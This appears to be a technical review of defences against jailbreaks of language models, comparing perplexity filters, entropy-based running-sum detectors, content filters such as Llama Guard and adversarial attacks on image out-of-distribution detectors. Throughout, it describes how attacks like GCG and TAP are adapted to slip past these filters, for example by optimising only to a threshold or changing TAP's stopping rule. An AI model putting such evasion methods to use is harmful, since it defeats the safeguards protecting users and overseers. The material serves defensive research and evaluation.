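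How well a perplexity filter detects a fluent attack depends as much on the ordinary text as on the attack. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports how well perplexity detected fluent documents planted in three collections that a question-answering system searches, with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model. The AUROC was 0.760 on one collection of general questions, 0.548 on another and 0.197 on financial texts. The genuine financial texts had an average perplexity of 20.1, against 11.4 for the planted documents, so the detector ranked most of the attacks as more ordinary than the genuine material.

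An AUROC of 0.197 would become 0.803 if the defender flagged unusually low perplexity instead. But that filter would penalise the clearest genuine passages, and it would do badly on the collection where attacks tended to have higher perplexity.

The attacks also differed in how well their prompts were written. AutoDAN checked the likelihood of every new token, and Actor Critic and TAP used language models that could revise a draft. The diffusion model had only about 2.3 billion parameters and generated text without any instruction about what a user might ask. Its candidates were poorly written, and so were the resulting prompts.

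### What does "fluent" guarantee?

A perplexity filter can't flag an attack without also flagging every ordinary text that has a higher perplexity. The lower an attack ranks among ordinary texts, the more of them the filter must flag to catch it. An AutoDAN suffix with a perplexity of 12 scores lower than more than half of user prompts, so a filter that catches it must also flag more than half of them. A typical prompt from the diffusion model has a higher perplexity than at least 95% of real prompts, so a filter can catch it while flagging at most 5% of them.

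This guarantee holds for every threshold, but only for one scoring model, one way of dividing up the text and one set of ordinary texts. If a defender changes any of these, the attack's rank may change, so an attack that is fluent by one measure may not be fluent by another. Calling an attack "readable" therefore doesn't show that it will pass a particular filter.

Low perplexity also does not make a prompt effective. Most of the human-style prompts failed on most of the models, and a single fluent suffix usually failed too. Even when a prompt works, a filter on the model's reply may catch the harmful content.

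A text can have low perplexity and still be harmful, because perplexity measures how probable the words are, not what the model is being asked to do. A role-play jailbreak, for example, can be as predictable as an innocent request for a short story.

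## How much does a perplexity filter cost an attacker who adapts to it?

An attack that passes a filter may still need more computation than it would without one. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues measured this difference in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (ICML 2025). When they adapted the strongest of five attacks to a perplexity filter, its average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%. The filter had a much larger effect on one model, and an even larger one with a stricter threshold.

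Boreiko and colleagues mainly wanted to compare attacks fairly. Published jailbreaks differ greatly in fluency and in the computation they use, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Image researchers handle a similar problem by limiting how far an attacker may change each picture. Boreiko and colleagues use a perplexity filter to limit attackers to prompts that could plausibly occur in ordinary text.

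### A filter that counts pairs of tokens

The filter relies on a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it and ignores everything earlier. Boreiko and colleagues built the model by counting neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. If C stands for a count, the basic estimate is

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) = C(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) / C(xᵢ₋₁)

The filter estimates how likely each token is to follow the one before it. If "of" appears a million times and "the" follows it 250,000 times, "the" has a one in four probability after "of". The filter uses these probabilities to calculate perplexity over windows of eight tokens, and Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text passes.

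In effect, the filter limits how many unusual pairs each window can contain. Suppose that ordinary pairs have a probability of one in a hundred, rare pairs one in a million, and the perplexity threshold is 1,500. A window with two rare pairs and six ordinary ones has a perplexity of 1,000 and passes. Replacing one of the ordinary pairs with a third rare pair raises the perplexity to about 3,200, and the window fails.

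Boreiko and colleagues preferred counts to a neural scorer partly because a table of counts applies the same test to attacks on every model, whereas the strictness of Jain and colleagues' filters depended on the model under attack. Counts are also easy to interpret, because a researcher can see which pair of tokens made a window look unusual and how often that pair occurs in real text.

A bigram model cannot detect nonsense made from common word pairs. For example, every pair of neighbouring words in "one of the first time to be a lot of the other" is common, but the whole means nothing. Passing a bigram filter is therefore weaker evidence of fluency than a low perplexity from a neural model.

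### Success after adaptation

Boreiko and colleagues ran the five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The attacks included GCG and PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model complies. They ran each attack in its original form and in an adapted form that had to produce prompts the filter would accept.

The filter worked about as well as the filters of 2023 against attacks that hadn't been adapted to it, and GCG's original suffixes almost never succeeded. Attacks that optimise tokens directly remained effective once they were adapted to the filter, and they did better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt.

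The adapted attacks only had to get perplexity below the filter's threshold. This was easier than the task in Jain and colleagues' failed adaptive attack, which rewarded lower perplexity throughout the search. With a threshold, the optimiser gains nothing by making a passing prompt more fluent, so it can choose whichever passing prompt is most likely to make the model comply.

The analysis of token pairs found that the original attacks made heavy use of pairs that are very rare or absent in real text, and that adaptation shifted them towards more common pairs. The effective attacks still used some unusual pairs, including ones typical of Reddit posts or computer code. Such pairs are rare in most writing, but a filter that passes nearly all natural text has to let them through.

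The filter's effect differed greatly between models. On Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63%. On the other nine models it fell by only about six points on average. One possible reason is that fewer suffixes work on a model that is harder to jailbreak, so the filter is more likely to remove all the ones the optimiser can find.

### What a stricter threshold costs ordinary users

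The table shows the trade-off between attack success and rejected text for the strongest attack on Llama 2 7B.

| Share of natural text that passes | Natural text rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | About 25% |

The last figure comes from only 50 of the 300 requests, so chance could shift it by about 12 points either way. The stricter threshold still clearly made the attack much less successful.

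The second threshold also rejected fifty times as much ordinary text as the first. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would reject about 1,000 of them at the first threshold and 50,000 at the second. If the service also received 1,000 attacks a day and caught every one at the second threshold, attacks would make up about 2% of the rejected prompts.

These rejections would affect some users more than others. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity is too high, so a long prompt has more chances of being rejected than a short one. If the text used for the counts contains little of a language, many ordinary word pairs in that language will also look rare. Suppose 1% of a service's prompts are in such a language and account for all the rejections. The filter could then pass 99.9% of prompts overall while rejecting one in ten in that language. A developer therefore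 needs to know the rejection rate for each language as well as the average.

A 95% threshold would not stop every attack either. The filter that Zhu and colleagues used rejected 10% of real user prompts, twice as many as a 95% threshold would, yet it did not lower the success rate of their fluent suffixes. The two filters measured perplexity differently, but the comparison suggests that the 25% figure depends on the attack as well as the threshold.

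### The price in computation

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted an attack to a filter based on neural perplexity and again tested it on 50 requests. It succeeded on 62%, the same rate as against the count-based filter. But passing the neural filter took about seven times as much computation as the unfiltered attack, compared with 1.5 times for the count-based filter. With so few requests, each success rate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so one filter may prevent somewhat more attacks than the other.

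The gap in computation probably arises because an attacker has to run the filter too. Looking up a count takes almost no work for either the defender or the attacker, so the optimiser can quickly discard any candidate that would fail. To do the same with a neural filter, it has to run a language model on the candidates.

A higher failure rate also raises the attacker's costs. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, combines the two effects in a single measure:

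cost per successful jailbreak = average cost per request / attack success rate

Dividing this by the computation per success without a defence shows how many times more computation an attacker needs for each success. If the 1.5-fold increase held for all 300 requests on Llama 2 7B, the computation per success would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 82/63, or about two. With the neural filter, the same calculation gives a factor of about nine. These are rough estimates, because Boreiko and colleagues report the median computation and the formula requires the average.

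### Is the extra cost a real defence?

Security engineers often judge a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. Like Jain and colleagues, they see value in a defence that only increases this effort, because attackers have limited budgets and choose the methods that offer the best return. Jain and colleagues had pointed to a possible precedent in image recognition, where one defence remained unbroken perhaps only because attacking it took too much computation.

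A perplexity filter stops attackers who run published optimisers without changing them. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports a test of a filter that used ten-token windows and a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. The filter cut the success rates of GCG and three other existing attacks to near zero, but the paper's own new attack, which avoids high-perplexity text, still often succeeded.

The filter may also complement other safeguards. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter model with a version given extra safety training on harmful natural-language requests. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A perplexity filter could counter the increase in GCG's success, at least until attackers adapted to it.

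An attacker can switch methods instead of adapting to the filter. On Qwen2.5 7B, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half the requests. GCG needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion, and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates 23 trillion.

Text written by a language model usually passes a perplexity filter without extra work from the attacker. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a filter using GPT-2 left the success rates of three attacks that use such text unchanged, at 57%, 76% and 45% against the same model. For an attacker who can use one of these, it makes little difference whether the filter multiplies the work GCG requires by 1.5 or by seven. Attackers who copy jailbreaks from the internet may also avoid the extra work, since the filter that Pratap and colleagues tested flagged none of the prompts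 in their collection.

Switching to prompts written by a language model may not always be enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed GCG only ten steps, whereas a standard run has 500. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, optimising tokens worked better than having a language model write the prompt. An attacker facing a resistant model may therefore still need to optimise tokens, which takes more compute, and to spend the extra compute needed to get past the filter.

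The extra computing time can be small in absolute terms. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. A sevenfold increase would bring that to at most about 20 minutes. A full run of 500 steps would take much longer, but Nasr and colleagues argue that even a few days of processor time is far less than breaking a cipher would take. They do not consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

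Attackers can also use less compute by optimising against a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on a model with half a billion parameters and used them on one with eight billion. The suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests, but the researchers didn't have to run the search on the larger model.

The measured increase comes from one adapted attack, and a better attack might need less computation. Jain and colleagues asked whether researchers could prove a lower limit on the computation required to defeat a defence. Measuring how much computation known attacks use cannot establish such a limit.

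### Raising the cost and preventing success

A success rate at one budget does not show whether a filter prevents attacks or only delays them. The 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B is consistent with either. If every request had an independent 25% chance of success on each run, ten runs would succeed on 94% of requests, so the filter would only delay the attacker. But if a working prompt existed for only a quarter of the requests, further runs would not raise the success rate.

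Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring success as the attacker's budget grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for the suffixes they transferred between models. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off near 15%, which suggests that a larger budget for the same attack would not have helped. A different attack might have done better, and none of the attacks they tested was designed to defeat a filter.

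The difference between stopping an attack and slowing it matters more when a developer uses an anomaly detector in training. A human attacker may give up when a jailbreak becomes too expensive, but in training the developer pays for the optimisation and continues it because it is also meant to improve the policy. A penalty that only slows the search for outputs that fool the judge could still help if training ended early enough, but expense alone would not make the optimiser stop.

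### How the 2023 result changes

Jain and colleagues thought, after their own adaptive attack failed, that success might require a much stronger text optimiser. Boreiko and colleagues later succeeded by adapting existing attacks. Jonas Geiping was an author on both papers.

Part of the difference arises because Boreiko and colleagues' main filter rejected far less ordinary text than the 2023 filters did. The new results therefore overturn the 2023 finding most clearly for filters that reject almost no ordinary text. A stricter filter, such as the one with the 95% threshold, can still stop many adapted attacks on some models, but it rejects ordinary text about as often as the 2023 filters did.

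## Can better detectors catch fluent attacks?

Perplexity averages how unlikely each token is under a model, over a whole text or a window, and ignores where the unlikely tokens fall. A fluent suffix could have the same average as ordinary text and still alter how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token. Some researchers have built detectors for this. Others ignore probability and use classifiers to detect harmful text.

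### A running sum of uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, observed that optimised suffixes often leave a model less certain about what comes next, and that the change persists. They measure this uncertainty as entropy. At each position t in a text, a language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v) of coming next, and the entropy is

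H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If the model gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If it gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before the next token appears, so unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on which token that turns out to be. An optimiser benefits from high-entropy positions because it can choose among many plausible tokens without losing fluency.

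Typical entropy differs between models, so the detector needs a baseline. It takes one from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. The baseline μ is the median entropy over the system prompt's tokens. The spread σ is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ, which approximates the standard deviation but is less sensitive to a few extreme values. The detector then expresses the entropy at each of the user's tokens in units of that spread:

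Z_t = (H_t − μ) / σ

Finally, it keeps a running sum that starts at zero and can't fall below it:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k)

The constant k is an allowance that stops small rises from adding up, although Alshaalan and Rodrigues set it to 0 in their main tests. The detector raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h. This rule, called CUSUM, dates from 1954.

Take two invented six-token prompts, with k = 0 and h = 3.5.

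| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated spike, Z | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Isolated spike, W | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sustained rise, Z | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sustained rise, W | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** |

Z averages zero in both prompts, so a detector using the average could not tell them apart. A detector using the highest single value would give the first prompt the higher score. The running sum raises an alarm only for the second prompt, at the sixth token. It also estimates that the suffix begins just after the last token at which W was zero, here the third token.

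Real alarms take longer to trigger. For Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues show a threshold of about 44, so a suffix whose entropy averages two units above the baseline would need 22 tokens to reach it. A short suffix might end before then. Long ordinary prompts could trigger false alarms, because with k = 0 random fluctuations tend to carry the sum higher the longer it runs.

### A test matched for perplexity

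Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five optimisers, including GCG and AutoDAN, and 1,012 ordinary prompts. Half of the ordinary prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and half from a collection of instructions. They chose these prompts to match the perplexity distribution of the fluent attacks, which made perplexity nearly useless for detection, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six chat models they used.

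On Llama 2 7B, the entropy detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter. The F1 score gives equal weight to the share of attacks caught and the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Half the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.67. The entropy detector beat that baseline by 0.15, about twice the windowed filter's margin of 0.07.

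The advantage was smaller on most of the other models. The two methods tied on Vicuna-7B, although the windowed filter had the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.82). Raising k to 0.5 made the entropy detector perform worse than the windowed filter on both Vicuna models.

To find out where the improvement came from, Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages. They also compared the running sum with a rule that uses only the single highest value. The table gives F1 scores on Llama 2 7B.

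| Quantity measured at each token | Highest single value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Using a running sum made much more difference than choosing between log-probability and entropy, though the sum worked better with log-probability. Fluent attacks therefore left a trace in the likelihoods, but averaging removed most of it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for their main tests because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

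The entropy detector had a high false positive rate. In a separate test with 724 attacks and 790 ordinary prompts of matching perplexity, it caught 84% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 29% of the ordinary prompts. A windowed filter caught 82% and wrongly flagged 37%. The false positive rate might differ on everyday traffic, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the ordinary prompts to be hard for a perplexity filter.

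The entropy detector performed better when ordinary prompts were even more unusual. With ordinary prompts chosen to have about three times the attacks' perplexity, and a retuned threshold, it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 18% of the ordinary prompts. At the threshold that gave its best F1 score, the windowed filter flagged 99% of the ordinary prompts. A service whose users write in many languages or paste in technical text might benefit most from the entropy detector.

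### Attacks left out of the tuning

The detector needs no training, but someone has to choose its threshold. In the main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose it using examples of all five kinds of attack. In a harder test, they left out one kind, set the threshold using the others and measured performance on the missing kind. The detector's average F1 score fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, and the best windowed filter scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

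Much of this fall probably occurs because the F1 score drops when attacks are rare, and each kind of attack supplied only 100 to 312 prompts. A detector that catches 84% of attacks and flags 20% of ordinary prompts has an F1 score of 0.82 on a balanced set. With 200 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts, the same two rates give 0.59. The entropy detector's AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common attacks are, remained close to the windowed filter's. The detector could still rank new attacks above most ordinary prompts, but it had lost its advantage over the older filter.

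None of the 1,012 attacks came from an optimiser aimed at this detector. Some of the GCG suffixes were adaptive, but against a different safeguard, Llama Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might look for suffixes that cause little change in entropy. Judging by the attacks that defeated count-based perplexity filters, an optimiser could do this by rejecting any candidate whose running sum reaches the threshold and picking the most effective of the rest. Nobody has reported whether enough effective suffixes would remain.

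### Trends inside the model and across a conversation

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, that the order of the entropy values matters more than their average. They estimated next-token probabilities from the middle layers of three models, skipping the later layers. A prompt's average entropy was a weak predictor of whether it was harmful. Whether entropy tended to rise or fall over the course of the prompt was a much better predictor, and the signal was stronger in the middle layers than in the last one.

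Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but with rising entropy in Gemma. A running sum that counts only rises would miss a falling trend, so a developer would have to check the direction of the trend for each model.

These results provide little evidence about optimised suffixes, because Nikolenko and colleagues used harmful requests from standard benchmarks and did not check whether the models complied. The separation also shrank when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, so the trend may partly reflect how people phrase benchmark requests.

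A running sum can't detect an attack if the scores it adds up don't drift. Pratap and colleagues applied the CUSUM rule to whole conversations, adding up a harmfulness score for each turn instead of the entropy of each token. The attacks split a harmful goal into four turns that each looked innocent. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of those, slightly less often than in the conversations where no jailbreak succeeded (15.1%).

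Pratap and colleagues had not tuned the attacks to the monitor. The monitoring scheme's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, which Pratap and colleagues attribute to that benchmark's individual turns looking more suspicious. The comparison isn't exact, because the developers did not specify how to add up the evidence and Pratap and colleagues supplied the CUSUM rule.

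### Filters that judge content

A content filter is meant to detect harmful material regardless of how likely the wording is. It can check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. Checking the reply is appealing because an attacker can disguise a request but usually wants a reply that is openly useful.

*Logit-Gap Steering* compares the two approaches on the same attacks. Li and Liu tested the perplexity filter described earlier and a version of Llama Guard that checked the models' replies. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests on which at least one of eight suffixes worked, averaged over 13 models.

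| Kind of suffix | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Content filter on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| GCG | 64.7 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Fluent | 76.9 | 76.0 | 17.5 |

Unlike the perplexity filter, the content filter greatly reduced all three success rates, blocking between 52% and 56% of each kind of attack. Its input did not include the suffix, so making the suffix fluent did not help the attacker get past it. Fluent suffixes still succeeded about twice as often as GCG's, probably because their failures overlapped less.

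The content filter was much less effective than average on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that best resisted the attacks, where it reduced the fluent suffixes' success rate only from 37.9% to 30.4%. Adding the perplexity filter to the content filter barely changed the fluent attack's average success rate, which stayed between 16.6% and 17.5%.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks and filters. They collected 417 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and ran nine attacks on five open models. They counted the attempts that got past a filter that checked both the prompt and the reply. Without a filter, for example, the TAP attack succeeded on 98% of requests with Mistral-7B. Llama Guard let through 8% of TAP's attempts, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model used as a filter, let through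 1%.

Attacks that hid the meaning of a request did better. DrAttack, which breaks a request into simpler parts, got 26% of its attempts on Mistral-7B past Llama Guard. This pass rate includes attempts that failed as attacks.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. Judging that conclusion also requires the false positive rates. The table gives each filter's results on requests with no jailbreak attached.

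| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard caught almost every attack in the study, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detections don't show that it can recognise an attack. Llama Guard's figures are much more useful. The harmless requests were deliberately difficult; for example, a filter wrongly flagged a request for a history of bomb technology. The false positive rates would probably be lower on everyday requests.

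Content filters are also slower than a running sum. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured about half a second per prompt for Llama Guard, while their own detector reuses probabilities the chat model has already calculated. They therefore tried using the entropy detector to select the prompts Llama Guard should check. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to Llama Guard, and the F1 score stayed about the same (0.82 against 0.81).

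The saving creates a weakness because Llama Guard never checks a prompt that the entropy detector passes, so an attacker needs to get past only one of the two. If both checked every prompt and either could block it, the attacker would have to get past both, but the developer would lose the saving and probably block more ordinary prompts by mistake.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Most of the evidence for content filters comes from attacks that were not designed to evade them. Xin and colleagues ran one small adaptive test, using TAP against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. TAP normally stops searching once a language model grading the reply gives it the top score. In this test, the reply also had to pass the filter before the search stopped.

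| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average search rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, no filter | 97.6% | 2.03 |
| Normal, with filter | 28.4% | 2.03 |
| Adapted, with filter | 88.3% | 3.42 |

One change to the stopping rule recovered most of the success that the filter had prevented. Xin and colleagues emphasise that the attack still fell short of 97.6% and needed more rounds. Dividing the average rounds by the success rate, as in the earlier formula, gives about 2.1 rounds per success with no filter and 3.9 for the adapted attack, so the filter nearly doubled the attacker's work. An attacker who ignored the filter would have needed about 7.1 rounds per success, so adapting also reduced the work.

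The same pattern holds much more widely. Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to overcome most of twelve published defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will hold. Nasr and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell attackers how the defence works, give them substantial computing power and include humans among them.

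They still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But they warn that safety classifiers, as machine-learning models, are themselves open to adversarial inputs and reward hacking. A content filter is in effect another learned judge, trained to predict what people would call harmful. If a developer used one in training to protect a reward model, the optimiser could learn to fool the filter as well as the reward model.

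## Do out-of-distribution detectors for images fail in the same way?

Optimisers can also get past image detectors, and more easily than they got past perplexity filters. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had difficulty optimising a suffix to be both fluent and effective, but by 2017 other researchers had already produced images that both fooled a classifier and evaded a detector.

### Ten detectors in 2017

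Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors looked for adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. This task is narrower than OOD detection, but in both cases the attacker must fool one model without being flagged by another.

An attacker who knew a detector's parameters could defeat all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple images. The attacks minimised a sum of this kind:

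‖x′ − x‖² + c·(L_class(x′) + L_det(x′))

Here x is the original image and x′ the changed one. L_class is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, L_det is low when the detector accepts the image, and c sets the balance between fooling the two models and keeping the change small. For a detector based on how common an image's internal features are, Carlini and Wagner used

L_det(x′) = max(0, a(x′) − T)

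This term becomes zero once the anomaly score a(x′) falls below T, so the attack only has to pass a threshold, as in Boreiko and colleagues' attacks on count-based perplexity filters. Carlini and Wagner set T to the median score of the training images, so a successful attack image had a lower anomaly score than half of them.

To evade this detector on handwritten digits, the attacker had to change the picture more. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people could begin to notice it. On small colour photographs, the detector failed even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. In 80% of cases, the changed photograph had a lower anomaly score than the original.

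Another detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which its answers varied. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attempts. Carlini and Wagner found that their objective was badly scaled for gradient descent, and when they replaced it, 98% of attempts succeeded. The first result alone would have made the detector look more robust than it was, and Jain and colleagues' unsuccessful attack on the perplexity filter could mislead readers in the same way. This detector was still the hardest of the ten to beat. Attackers had to distort colour photographs about five times as much to get past it, although people still could not see the change.

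### Three anomaly scores

OOD detectors for images usually take an existing classifier and calculate an anomaly score from its output or its internal features. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability. (Softmax is the step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities.) If p_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, then

a(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

An animal classifier might give a clear photograph of a dog a probability of 0.97 for "dog", so the photograph's anomaly score is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. If the classifier's highest probability for a photograph of a mailbox is 0.40, that photograph scores 0.60. The score fails when the classifier gives a high probability to any class for an image of something that wasn't in its training data.

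The second score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Miao and colleagues used as a penalty on a reward model's internal features. For images, the features z are typically the numbers that a network computes just before its final classification step. The detector finds the average features μ_k of the training images in each class, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. It then calculates

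MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

a(x) = min_k MD_k(z)

Strictly, this is the square of the distance to the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the formula squares each feature's difference from the class average, divides it by that feature's variance and adds up the results. Suppose an image differs from the nearest average by 1 on each of two features, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The first adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 100.

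The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, MD₀(z), which treats all the training images as a single group and ignores their classes:

a(x) = min_k [MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)]

An unusual feature unrelated to class, such as odd lighting, tends to raise both distances and mostly cancels out. The difference between the distances depends more on features that distinguish classes.

Researchers still use all three. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested them among 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network and found that no detector was best on every version. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of difficult outliers, a Mahalanobis-family score was the best of 21 or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. Even without an attack, the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the outliers at a threshold that accepted 95%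 of ordinary images.

### Why tiny changes add up

To make an unfamiliar image look ordinary, the attacker calculates the gradient of the anomaly score with respect to every pixel value and takes small steps against it:

x ← x − η·sign(∇a(x))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size η. After each step, the attacker pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Adding the step instead of subtracting it makes an ordinary image look strange to the detector.

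Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 1/255 lets each value change by at most 1. Many studies use 8/255, which is small enough that a person can still easily see what the picture shows.

A linear score shows why such small changes are enough. Take an image with two pixel values and the anomaly score

a(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

With ε = 0.01, the best attack lowers x₁ by 0.01 and raises x₂ by 0.01. The score falls by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. For a linear score with weights w₁, …, w_n, the largest possible fall is

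ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

Every pixel contributes, so the total fall in the score grows with the size of the image. Its importance depends on how it compares with the ordinary spread of scores. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The attack shifts the score by εn, while the standard deviation of the score over ordinary images is 0.25√n. The shift is therefore 4ε√n standard deviations, which for ε = 1/255 gives the following.

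| Image | Number of values | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two pixel values | 2 | 0.02 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 0.9 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 6.1 |
| 384×384, colour | 442,368 | 10.4 |

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect at any size. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.016 standard deviations. A detector can therefore be steady under camera noise and still fail against an optimiser. These figures only illustrate the trend, because real networks aren't linear and neighbouring pixels resemble one another.

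### Attacks at one brightness level

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked detectors in two ways, which they illustrate with a car that reads road signs. In an outlier attack, a slightly altered mailbox gets past the detector and the car treats it as a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign and the car does not stop.

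The attack changed both ordinary images and outliers by at most 1/255. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack, averaged over six collections of outliers. The detectors' ordinary images were either traffic signs or CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.92 → 0.10 | 0.98 → 0.73 |
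| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 → 0.33 | 0.98 → 0.70 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.96 |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on many miscellaneous images. On traffic signs, its AUROC stayed high, possibly because signs look unlike other images. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of the signs, the share of outliers accepted rose from 0.02% to 26%.

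*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested much stronger detectors on a harder task. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, whose pictures look similar but show different things. Fort puts human performance on this task at an AUROC of about 0.96. Most of the detectors used a vision transformer, a large network first trained on millions of other images. Another used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare each picture with the names of the ordinary and outlier categories.

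Fort changed only the outliers, again by at most 1/255.

| Anomaly score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP with category names | 0.95 | Below 0.10 |

The attack lowered one aeroplane picture's Mahalanobis score from about 2,800, which is typical for an outlier, to about 600. A typical ordinary image scored about 1,000, so a distributional penalty based on the Mahalanobis score would have been smaller for the aeroplane than for most of the reference data. These results come from 128 attacked images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

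Making the task easier did not help the detectors withstand the attack. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the ordinary images, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.99 before the attack and 0.34 after it. The relative version fell from 0.97 to 0.43, so it kept little of the advantage it had on the harder task. Accuracy on unaltered outliers was therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

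### Averaging detectors and shrinking the image

Fort found two things that reduced the damage. The first was averaging the anomaly scores of two different networks. With the Mahalanobis distance, the two networks had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55 under attack, and the averaged score had 0.69. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the networks had 0.70 and 0.69, and the averaged score had 0.79. (The paper's table lists the attack's effect on this last AUROC as a drop of 9.05 percentage points, but the values beside it, 97.69% and 78.64%, differ by 19.05.) The attacker knew about the averaging and followed the gradient of the combined score. Averaging probably helped because the same pixel change had to lower two scores whose gradients pointed in different directions.

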